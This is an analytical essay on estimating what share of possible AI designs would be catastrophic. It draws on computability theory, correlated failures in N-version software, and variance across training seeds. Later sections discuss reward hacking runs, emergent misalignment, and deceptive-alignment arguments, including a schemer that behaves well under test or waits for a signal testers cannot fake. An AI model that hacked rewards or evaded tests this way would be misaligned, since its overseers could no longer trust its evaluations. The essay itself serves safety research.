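Most people would agree that Müller's second computer is less natural than the first, and he looked for a mathematical reason. The rigged computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary computer needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. So perhaps unnatural computers are those that are hard for other computers to imitate.

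To turn this into a weighting, he imagined a random walk among all universal computers. Each step gives the current computer a random bit. After that, the computer responds to any further input exactly as some other computer would, and the walk moves to that other computer. If one of the two possible bits would leave the computer no longer universal, the walk uses the other bit. If the fraction of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that value would be the computer's natural weight. Averaging over all languages with these weights would give each design a probability that didn't depend on any particular language.

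The walk doesn't settle into a set of long-run weights. Müller constructed an endless series of universal computers, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. The walk passes from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first computer has at least about a 29% chance of never returning to it.

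Some smaller collections of computers do have long-run weights. In Müller's example, every computer in the collection switches to imitating one chosen machine whenever a chosen string of bits appears in the input. But the weights depend on the choice of machine and string. Müller also proved that if a collection has long-run weights, so does the collection obtained by relabelling all its outputs in any computable way.

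He concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on language must fail, because objects can always be written as strings in more than one way. This is an argument, not a theorem like his results about the walk. His example is a box of gas, where a description could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Designs have the same ambiguity, since engineers can save the same neural network in different file formats. Whether a sensible file format is simpler than a rigged one also depends on the language used to measure simplicity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies the same circularity in a proposal to allow only computers that a reference computer can imitate with a short program, since the proposal leaves open which reference computer to use.

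In the 2026 online exchange about random goals, the critic imagined AIXI with a slot for a value function, filled by a random string of bits, with shorter strings more likely. He would have bet at 999,999 to 1 against getting an AI that wanted to spend its time building anime cat-girls. The other participant granted that some ways of encoding values look stranger than others, but said the probability was undefined because no encoding was privileged. Both seem partly right. The bet is reasonable for any encoding that wasn't written with cat-girls in mind, but it covers only one odd goal. The total share of catastrophic goals could still vary a lot between reasonable encodings.

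### Where the goal is stored

Even within one language, the proportion depends on whether a design has to contain the value specification. In an invented population of 1,001 designs, all share the same machinery for learning and planning. One follows the specification, which we assume is safe. Each of the others pursues a different simple goal, such as making paperclips, and is catastrophic. The shared machinery takes the same number of bits in every design, so only the bits each design adds to it affect the proportion.

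| How the specification reaches the agent | Extra bits to follow it | Extra bits for each wrong goal | Proportion leading to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied as an input | 5 | 20 | 3% |
| Written into the design | 500 | 20 | almost exactly 100% |

The agents would do the same things in both rows, but the safe design takes more bits to describe in the second. In the first row, it needs only a short instruction to pursue whatever the input describes. Its weight is 2^(−5), or 1/32, while all the other designs together have a weight of 1,000 × 2^(−20), or about 1/1,049. In the second row, the safe design needs 500 bits to spell out a complicated human goal, and its share of the total weight is a decimal with 147 zeros after the point.

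AIXI resembles the first row. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) defines the agent completely in a single expression, and the agent's rewards come from outside. The definition contains nothing about what people want, so its length does not depend on how complicated their wants are.

The instruction to follow the input may be longer than five bits. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the text of a talk, compares this instruction to a duckling's rule for finding its mother. "Follow the first thing you see" is a short rule, but it fails if a human raises the duckling. An AI might similarly learn to obey a certain computer, or whoever sits in a certain chair. In the invented population, lengthening a correct instruction from 5 bits to 10 raises the proportion of catastrophes from 3% to 49%. At 20 bits, the proportion is 99.9%.

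The talk also argues that a schemer's program can be short. It needs only a simple long-term goal, because the schemer can work out at runtime what its builders want. This takes computing time but doesn't lengthen the program. An honest agent could work out the details at runtime too, but it would still need an accurate instruction about whose wishes to follow, so the comparison again depends on how many bits that instruction takes.

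One reason to use the first row is that every team is given the same specification, so none has to invent it. But giving an agent a specification doesn't make the agent pursue it. If teams train their agents instead of programming them to read a goal, each agent may have to store its goal internally, and the second row could be more accurate.

### A guide to truth or a guide to engineering

The main defence of simplicity concerns hypotheses. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data (Occam's razor), and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents Solomonoff's prior as a solution to the old problem of which prior probabilities to start with. The prior mixes the predictions of all the hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight and updating the weights as data arrive. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down, the mixture gives the data at least 2^(−100) times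 the probability that the true hypothesis gives them, however much data there is. The mixture can therefore never fall behind the true hypothesis by more than a fixed factor, while a wrong hypothesis usually falls further behind as data accumulate.

Sterkenburg doubts that the guarantee comes from simplicity. If a hypothesis has any starting weight w, the mixture gives the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them. The guarantee comes from including every hypothesis, and it would still hold if a few complicated ones had the largest weights. The full mixture also can't be computed. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations to it don't always converge on the same predictions, so a forecaster who uses one can't count on more data to remove the effect of her choice.

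Even if the defence succeeds, it supports expecting the world to follow simple laws, but engineers don't pick their designs by drawing random bits. The shortest program that plays perfect chess searches every possible continuation of the game, which no computer could finish. Weighting by length alone strongly favours this program over the much longer ones that programmers write, which finish in time.

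Shorter programs take less work to write, other things being equal, and trained neural networks seem to favour simple functions. Neither fact supports a penalty as steep as 2^(−L) for a program of L bits. Suppose a team adds a check that shuts its machine down when something looks wrong, and the check takes 100 bits, at most a few lines of code. The version without the check then gets about 10^30 times the weight of the version with it, even though a careful team might be more likely to build the version with it.

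Someone who trusts Occam's razor can avoid this problem by applying it to theories about how teams work instead of to the designs. For example, the theory that teams add checks after accidents is short, but it predicts long programs. Records of past projects can be evidence for or against that theory, but not for or against a weight that depends only on a program's length.

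## Weighting designs by how likely people are to build them

A more direct approach is to weight each design by the probability that somebody will build it. Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s, when they wanted to know whether N-version programming could make flight controls and similar software safer. In this method, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail at the same time, which depends on the programs that teams are likely to write.

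### A population of programs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) imagines a population of programmers who would all write software to one specification. The population could be real people, or it could be "conceptual", meaning what would happen if a project ran many times. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes the same model using a population of every program that anyone could write to the specification. A measure S gives each program the probability that a project produces it, so S depends on the building process.

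Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that this population is finite, and that many of the strings of zeros and ones in it have no chance of coming out of a real project.

A demand, x, is one occasion on which a program has to respond, such as a set of sensor readings. Each demand has a probability Q(x) of being the next to arrive. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly written program fails on x:

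θ(x) = the sum of S(π) over all programs π that fail on x.

Suppose a project could produce only three programs, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last two fail on demand x. Then θ(x) is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Averaging θ over all demands, weighted by Q(x), gives E[θ], the probability that a program drawn with those probabilities fails on a random demand.

We can apply this to AI by treating a demand as the surroundings in which somebody switches an agent on, and a failure as a catastrophe. θ(x) is then the proportion of friendly designs that would lead to catastrophe in surroundings x. (If a design is catastrophic only some of the time, we multiply its weight by that probability.) The figures of 10% and 90% in the earlier example of five designs, A to E, were values of θ for two choices of S.

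### Why separate teams fail together

Suppose two teams write their programs independently. On a given demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the demands gives E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the failures were independent, the probability would be just (E[θ])². The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the demands that ever arrive are equally difficult. Otherwise, programs from separate teams will fail together more often than independence predicts.

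Take two equally likely demands, one much harder than the other:

| | Hard demand | Easy demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Two programs both fail | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.3², or 0.09. The actual probability is 0.13, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of θ. If one program has failed, the demand was probably the hard one, so the probability that the other failed too rises from 30% to 43% (0.13/0.3).

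Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they calculated with invented values. In one case, about 99% of demands cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails about twice in 10,000 demands. A majority vote among five versions reduces this about a hundredfold, whereas an engineer who assumed that versions fail independently would expect a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. To get below one failure in a billion demands, she would need 17 versions instead of the five she had planned.

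If θ is above one half on some demand, majority voting makes failure on that demand more likely. With θ = 0.6, a single program fails 60% of the time and a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time, rising towards 100% as more versions are added. The same arithmetic applies to the hope that safe AIs will outnumber and restrain unsafe ones. The proportion of unsafe designs has to be below one half in the surroundings that actually occur, and a low average over all possible surroundings doesn't guarantee that.

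Engineers dislike dependence between failures because their systems fail only when several versions fail at once. If a single bad AI is enough for a catastrophe, dependence lowers the risk. In the example with two demands, the probability that at least one program fails is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.13 = 0.47, compared with 0.51 if the failures were independent.

### Teams that work in different ways

So far both teams have drawn from the same S. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own measure. Teams using method A draw from S_A and have difficulty function θ_A, and teams using method B draw from S_B and have θ_B. A program from each method then gives

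P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A has difficulties of 0.5 and 0.1 on the two demands, and method B has 0.1 and 0.5. Each method still fails 30% of the time, but the probability that a program from A and a program from B both fail is 0.05 on either demand, lower than the 0.09 that independence would give.

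Littlewood and Miller also showed that the choice of program and the choice of demand play symmetrical roles. Let φ(π) be the probability that a particular program π fails on a random demand. A randomly chosen program given two random demands fails on both with probability (E[φ])² + Var(φ). In the earlier example of two populations with an average risk of 50%, φ has variance 0.25 in population A, where each design always or never fails, and zero in population B. A randomly chosen design therefore fails twice in a row with probability 50% in A and 25% in B.

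### What "independently built" means

In this model, two programs are built independently if the draw that produces one does not affect the draw that produces the other. Salako and Strigini call this the independent sampling assumption. It does not imply that the programs fail independently.

Two teams can have the same teachers, textbooks and blind spots and still satisfy the assumption, because S already includes shared habits. For example, if programmers tend to forget leap years, θ is high for 29 February, but one team's forgetting doesn't cause the other's.

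The assumption breaks down when something uncertain affects both teams. Suppose a team asks the project manager what the specification means in some case x, and the manager sends the answer to everyone. The answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. Each team fails on x with probability 0.9 after a wrong answer and 0.05 after a right one. Then:

- one team fails with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22;
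- both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.164.

If the failures were independent, the probability of both would be 0.22², or about 0.05. The failures are now linked even on a single demand, whereas in Eckhardt and Lee's model they are linked only because we don't know which demand will arrive.

The manager may still have been right to answer. If each team would have failed on x half the time without an answer, both would have failed 25% of the time, which is worse than 16.4%. Salako and Strigini make this point against engineers who want complete isolation between teams, which they also doubt is achievable. Boeing's engineers had the same worry about isolation but drew a different conclusion. They decided against diverse application software for the 777 airliner because they thought isolating the teams would impede communication within the project.

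Whether two teams count as independent also depends on what we already know. Once we know that the manager's answer was wrong, each team fails with probability 0.9, and learning that one failed doesn't change the probability for the other. AI laboratories that start from the same published model are in a similar position. If we know what is wrong with the model, their remaining choices may be independent. If it has a defect that nobody knows about, one laboratory's failure is evidence that the others will fail too.

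### A flaw that every team inherits

The value specification is the most important influence that friendly designs share. Suppose it has a 30% chance of containing a flaw that would make every agent designed to follow it catastrophic, and that nothing else can go wrong. The expected proportion of catastrophic designs is then 30%, but the actual proportion is either 0 or 100%.

The formula for two failures gives the same result if we treat the specification as the uncertain condition. θ is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Two agents both fail with probability 0.3² + 0.21 = 0.3, the same probability as for a single agent.

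Suppose ten teams each build an agent, and the probability that all ten agents are safe is 0.7. If each agent instead had an independent 30% chance of failing, that probability would be 0.7^10, or about 0.03. Someone who knows only that "30% of designs are catastrophic" can't tell which situation she is in, even though all ten agents are about 25 times as likely to be safe in the first.

A realistic case would include both shared and independent errors. Suppose the shared specification again has a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, and each team also has its own 10% chance of making a fatal mistake if the specification is sound. The expected proportion of failures is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%, but the underlying failure rate is 100% if the specification is flawed and 10% if it is sound. All ten agents are safe with probability 0.7 × 0.9^10, or about 24%, compared with about 1% for ten independent agents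 with a 37% risk each.

Trials are also much more informative when all the agents would share any flaw. If safety depends only on their common specification, one agent that passes a fully realistic trial proves that the specification is sound and the others are safe, whereas a safe result from one of ten independent agents gives no evidence about the other nine.

If each of the ten teams had its own specification, with an independent 30% chance of a flaw, the chance that all ten agents fail would be only about six in a million. That would be a great improvement if one good agent could protect everyone from the rest. But if one bad agent were enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would fall from 70% to 3%.

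There is some evidence that specifications cause shared failures in ordinary software. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen's doctoral thesis (2008), summarises Peter Bishop's review of experiments with several versions of a program. A significant share of the faults were similar across versions, mainly because of the specification or the way people interpreted it. More formal notation reduced the faults that came from gaps and ambiguities, but it can't help much if a specification states the wrong thing precisely.

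### How often real programs fail together

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of independence in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities write Pascal programs for an imaginary missile-defence system without communicating with each other. Each program took radar data and computed whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

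Van der Meulen reports that every program failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with high confidence. Even so, they found that a majority vote among three versions was 20 to 50 times as reliable as a single version.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 language models, running in five coding tools, with three programming languages. Each of the 69 combinations produced one program from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 test cases.

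At least two programs failed on 429 of the million random cases. If each program had failed at its own rate but independently of the others, the expected number would have been about 115. Changing the tool or the programming language did not eliminate these shared failures.

Most of the overlap seems to come from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen launch conditions involve the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several coding tools.

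The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 cases. A three-program majority vote would then fail on those cases whenever at least two of its members belong to that group, as they do in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. That would average about 131 failures per trio, and Ron and colleagues measured 130.99, compared with 387.44 for single programs. On this reading, θ is about 0.38 (18/48) on those 419 cases, and at most one program fails on nearly all the others. If θ had been above one half on the shared cases, voting among more programs would have made failure on them more likely.

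The same experiment shows how much the proportion depends on what counts as failure. The average program failed on 0.04% of cases, but 21 of the 48 programs, or 44%, failed at least once. If a single failure in a million cases were fatal, 44% of the qualifying designs would be catastrophic. Another 21 programs never qualified, and counting them as failures would raise the figure to 61% of all attempts.

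Neither experiment has enough programs to estimate θ precisely. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analyses far more, first 36,123 programs for one specification and then 89,402 for 60 specifications. The programs came from a website that sets programming problems, accepts solutions from anyone and marks them automatically.

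Some people wrote more than one of the programs. In his thesis, which uses the same website, Van der Meulen counts 38,702 submissions by 13,575 people for a problem called "3n+1". He restricted his analyses to each person's first submission because later ones tended to have similar faults.

He found that for reliable programs, two programs fail together about a hundred times less often than one fails alone. That is a large gain, but it would be much larger if programs failed independently. For example, two independent programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together 10,000 times less often than one fails alone. The difficulty function shows how the smaller gain can arise. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that 1% of programs fail on each of those, and that no program fails on the rest. One program then fails once in 10,000 demands and two fail together once in a million,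 so the gain is only a hundredfold.

Van der Meulen found that failures of unreliable programs were close to independent. This is plausibly because (E[θ])² is large when programs fail often, so the variance adds little to it. As programs improve, a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones that many people make. Van der Meulen and Revilla also found that choosing two programs in different languages helped, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows, but the benefit appeared to be small.

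### From small programs to powerful agents

The formula for two failures is arithmetic, so it holds for powerful agents as well as for missile software. Weighting by S is less arbitrary than counting goals or strings of bits, because it uses how likely teams are to produce each design. The values of θ from these experiments are much harder to apply to AI.

One difficulty is that S changes as people learn. Of the 13,575 people who tried the 3n+1 problem, 41% got it right on their first submission and 83% on their last. The website told them each time whether their program worked. So whether most programs that people write for this problem are wrong depends on which submission we count. Teams that build AI get feedback too, but for failures that show up only as a catastrophe, the figure for first attempts is the one that matters.

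Testing can also remove some failures while leaving the shared ones in place. Popov and Littlewood extend the model to programs that people test and repair. They prove that if testers notice every failure and fix its cause without adding new faults, the probability of failure can't rise on any demand, though the variation between demands still can. Suppose testing reduces the difficulties in the earlier example from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0. The average falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the probability that two programs both fail falls from 0.13 to 0.08. But that probability was about 1.4 times what independence would give before testing, and is twice as much afterwards. If AI teams can test only the easy situations, their remaining failures will be concentrated in the same hard ones.

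S also depends on which methods teams choose. Suppose 80% of teams use a method with a 10% risk of catastrophe and 20% use one with a 60% risk. The proportion of catastrophic designs is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. If the shares are reversed, the proportion rises to 50%, although neither method has become riskier. This is useful to a regulator, who may be able to influence the choice of method. An estimate of S is therefore incomplete without a date and a list of methods. Ron and colleagues found that all six programs from one coding tool qualified, but only eight of 15 from another did. They warn that rerunning the experiment at a different date would probably change the exact failure counts.

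A harder problem is that we can't sample designs that nobody has built. Van der Meulen could estimate θ because thousands of people had already written the programs. For the first agents able to remake the world, S has to come from a forecast of who will build them, with what methods and under how much pressure. Forecasters can draw on evidence, but they will disagree, and publishing their estimates may change S. A team that reads that 90% of designs like its own are catastrophic might take more care, or it might quit while teams that don't believe the figure continue.

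The experiments also depended on having right answers. In the missile-defence experiments, a program failed if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. Even there, the right answer was sometimes a matter of choice, because the specification didn't say which of two ways to use to measure an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Some of the programs that Ron and colleagues counted as failing had simply measured the angle differently from the reference program. A text about human values leaves much more open, and there is no reference agent to compare the others with.

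Finally, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that demands arrive independently, with fixed probabilities. That is reasonable for a program that reads radar data and gives an answer. But a powerful agent changes the world it acts in, so its earlier actions affect the demands it meets later, and two designs may face different ones. We can avoid this problem, and give θ(x) a clear meaning again, by treating everything from the moment somebody switches the agent on as a single demand. Salako and Strigini allow for something similar when they count all the inputs to a flight-control system, from before take-off until after landing, as one demand.

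## Populations of trained neural networks

A laboratory can train the same network many times, varying only the random seed, and count how often the result goes wrong. The architecture (how the network's units connect), the training data, the objective and every other setting stay fixed. This is the clearest case of a well-defined proportion of designs, although nobody can sample designs that no team has built.

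Suppose the seed is a number with 32 binary digits, so there are about 4.3 billion seeds, and each seed always produces the same network. If 43 million of them lead to a network that fails some test, the proportion is 1%. There is a good reason to count the seeds equally here, because the laboratory draws its seed from a random number generator that makes them all about equally likely. The chance that a training run produces a failing network is therefore also roughly 1%. Training all 4.3 billion networks would be too expensive, but a few hundred runs would give a rough estimate.

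### Which functions training favours

Weighting seeds equally doesn't weight behaviours equally. Many settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can produce the same function, giving the same output for every input. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by two parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. If both are 1, the network copies its input. The other three settings always output 0, so this simpler function takes up three-quarters of the parameter space.

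Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training follows these shares. SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on small batches of data. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment on yes-or-no tasks, such as classifying film reviews, until each network got every training example right. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on a test set.

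Mingard and colleagues then compared how often SGD found each function with how often it would come up if someone drew parameters at random and discarded every network that got a training example wrong. For example, if only two functions fit the training data, and they take up 3% and 1% of the parameter space, random drawing would give the larger one 75% of the time. The two sets of probabilities matched closely. Among the functions that fit the data, the probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of functions, which were simple and accurate, had most of the probability. Settings such as the batch size made smaller differences. However, they had to estimate the random-drawing probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

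Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided that approximation by using networks whose parameters can only be +1 or −1, so that N parameters have exactly 2^N settings. They borrowed a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of those settings reach each level of accuracy. These are their results for one network that learned to recognise handwritten digits:

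| Training images | Accuracy on new images, typical random setting that fits the training images | Accuracy on new images, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

With 30 images, an estimate based on volume alone would badly understate what training produces. The gap generally shrinks with more data, though these networks are far smaller than modern ones. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in a simplified model of neural networks, random drawing generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. But Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks did better under random drawing, so there is no simple rule about width yet.

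For a real language model, the volumes are extremely small. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) moved away from a trained model with 31 million parameters in random directions and measured how far they could go before its behaviour changed noticeably. From these distances, they estimated that parameters drawn at random would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the surrounding region.

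That number doesn't measure how often training reaches the region, since training doesn't sample parameters at random. Comparisons between volumes are more useful. When Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training data and badly on other images, the region around it was smaller than the region around a normally trained one. That fits the idea that training is more likely to produce functions with large volumes, but they think the strictest version, in which a function's probability is exactly proportional to its volume, is probably false for real networks. They also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

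The proportion of seeds that produce a bad network depends on the volume of *starting* points from which training ends in one. Many runs could end in a tiny bad region if training leads into it from a large area. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points as future work. Even a good measurement of volume would not show which functions are catastrophic. None of these experiments involved a network that could pursue a dangerous goal.

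### What repeated runs show

Models from repeated training runs can score almost the same on an ordinary test but differ widely on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in random elements of the later training. On the usual test, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work showed that the models that handled such sentences well lie in a separate region of the parameter space from those that relied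 on shared words.

Other failures come from the training recipe. For example, one agent learned to go right because the coin was always on the right during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the training objective matters as well as the training data. Suppose an agent always goes right, and so misses the coin in the one level out of a thousand where it is somewhere else. The agent still gets 99.9% of the best possible average score, so training that only roughly maximises the average could leave its behaviour unchanged. Training that minimises the largest shortfall on any level would change it, because the agent scores nothing on that one level.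 In the paper's grid-world experiments, methods that targeted the largest shortfall were more resistant to wrong goals, though they didn't always succeed in minimising it.

Recent work on reward hacking shows the effects of both the seed and the recipe. Here, a coding AI is hacking if its programs pass the visible tests but fail the full set. *hacktrace* (2026) lists ten runs at each of two values of λ, a training setting that is presumably the strength of a penalty for hacking.

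| λ | Hacking | Collapsed (passed no tests) | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the share that hack are wide, about 35% to 93% at λ = 0 and 3% to 56% at λ = 10. If λ made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, according to a standard test for small samples.

The shares also depend on which runs we include and where we set the cutoff for hacking, and similar choices came up earlier with imaginary designs. If we exclude the collapsed runs, the share at λ = 0 rises from 70% to 88%. The one honest run left solved no problems by the full set of tests, so excluding it too gives 100%. At λ = 10, one run counted as hacking scored 33 percentage points higher on the visible tests than on the full set, and one counted as honest scored 25 points higher. Three runs in ten would count as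 hacking with a cutoff of 20 points, and one in ten with a cutoff of 50.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have run more repeated experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. They counted a resulting model as misaligned if it did significantly worse on 240 sentence completions than the same model trained on secure code. One model trained on insecure code wrote a threat to use a gun when completing a sentence about being betrayed.

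Two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Schreiber and Goldstein put the overall share at 28% of model and seed combinations. The three models that became misaligned with only one seed all did so with seed 200. That could be luck, since three such results would all fall on the same seed a quarter of the time by chance. But if a shared seed gave every model its examples in the same order, the runs of different models might not be independent.

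All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. The share of misaligned models also depends on when the team stops training, even with the data and architecture fixed. In five of the seven misaligned runs on code, an earlier saved version had learned at least 90% of the task and was still aligned.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original work on emergent misalignment, the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates change with the judge and the scoring threshold, and that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

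Some findings hold for every seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and data, and average harmfulness rose in every combination, though by varying amounts. Training on these data may therefore make the model more harmful in nearly every run, while the share of runs above some fixed level of harm could be anything from none to all.

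Experiments like these are rare because training is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), on biases in language models, uses three seeds and notes that even this is unusual. Retraining every model was too expensive for *SHARD* (2026), which presents an alignment method, so it instead reports five rounds of new answers from two trained models. These show how much one model's answers vary, but not what another training run would have produced. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between training runs was roughly twice the error margin researchers usually quote.

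### Finished models and published specifications

Developers now publish specifications of how their models should behave, so researchers can test finished models against a fixed text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) covers 12 leading models. An AI judge read OpenAI's entire specification and marked each answer as compliant, non-compliant, or ambiguous if the text didn't settle what was acceptable.

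Testing many models against one specification resembles the question about friendly designs, but a model's failures should count only if its builders were aiming at that specification. *SpecEval* (2025) avoids this problem by checking each developer's model against that developer's own specification, but then the designs no longer share one specification.

In both cases, the models are also just the ones that happened to exist. If three of the 12 broke a rule, the rate for those 12 would be 25%, but that wouldn't be the chance that a thirteenth model breaks the rule.

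### No failures in a hundred runs

Catastrophic failures might be much rarer than the failures in these experiments, and a few runs provide little evidence about rare events. If each run independently fails with probability p, the probability that 100 runs all succeed is (1 − p)^100. This is 4.8% at p = 3%, and lower for larger p. Researchers who see no failures in 100 runs can therefore reject any p above about 3%, using a 5% threshold. This limit is called the 95% upper bound, and when there are no failures in a large number of runs, it is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

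| Runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Schreiber and Goldstein's other seven models showed no misalignment from insecure code in two runs each. For any one of these models, two clean runs are compatible with a chance of misalignment as high as 78%. Even a hundred clean runs would not be very reassuring if a failure meant extinction, and laboratories don't train their largest models a hundred times.

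Testing each network on more prompts doesn't make up for a small sample of networks. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 networks, each from a different random seed, and gives each one 1,000 prompts without seeing a failure. Those 100,000 tests still cover only 100 networks. If 2% of seeds produce a dangerous network, there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that none of the 100 is dangerous, and then no number of prompts would reveal that other seeds produce dangerous networks.

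The bound also holds only if the test detects every bad network. If it detects only one in ten, a clean record in 100 runs limits the share of detectable failures to 3%, so the true share could be almost 30%. If bad networks always behave well during tests, as a successful schemer would, the test sets no bound on their share.

All 100 runs also use the same training recipe and usually start from the same pretrained model. The bound therefore applies to that recipe, not to other teams' recipes.

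### Estimating rare failures without finding one

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without waiting to see one. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that should never suggest anything like a doomsday device. Let M(x) be the assistant's suggestion for a project description x, and let C be a detector that outputs 1 if a suggestion would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from a stated distribution of descriptions.

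Red teams, people who try to provoke bad behaviour, look for descriptions that set off the detector. If these are rare enough, billions of attempts might not find one. The alternative is to look inside the network and estimate how rare they are without having to find one. Suppose the detector goes off only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for one description in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40).

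Features are often not independent, and the estimate can then be badly wrong. In the researchers' example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, computes the same answer again in its next layer, and checks whether the two agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't retain how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as separate coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance that they agree. At the time of writing, the Alignment Research Center's methods had not beaten simpler ones that deliberately sample more of the cases likely to cause trouble.

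A later paper in this line of work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), presents a method that is more efficient than sampling for a simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), but has good guarantees only before training. Training selects parameters for how they make the network behave, so a method that treats them as random no longer works well.

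Even rough estimates can be useful, because an AI that only pretends to be safe will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour should therefore be much higher than a harmless AI's, even if that probability is only one in a trillion. But the AI might wait for a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, or find catastrophic actions that the detector can't recognise. The researchers admit that they don't yet know how to build a good enough detector.

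The probability here is over inputs to one model, not over models. It corresponds to φ(π) in the software theory, the probability that a particular program fails on a random demand. To find the proportion of dangerous designs, a laboratory would have to estimate this probability for many trained networks and calculate the share with an unacceptable risk. It would still need to train networks from enough random seeds to catch rare bad ones.

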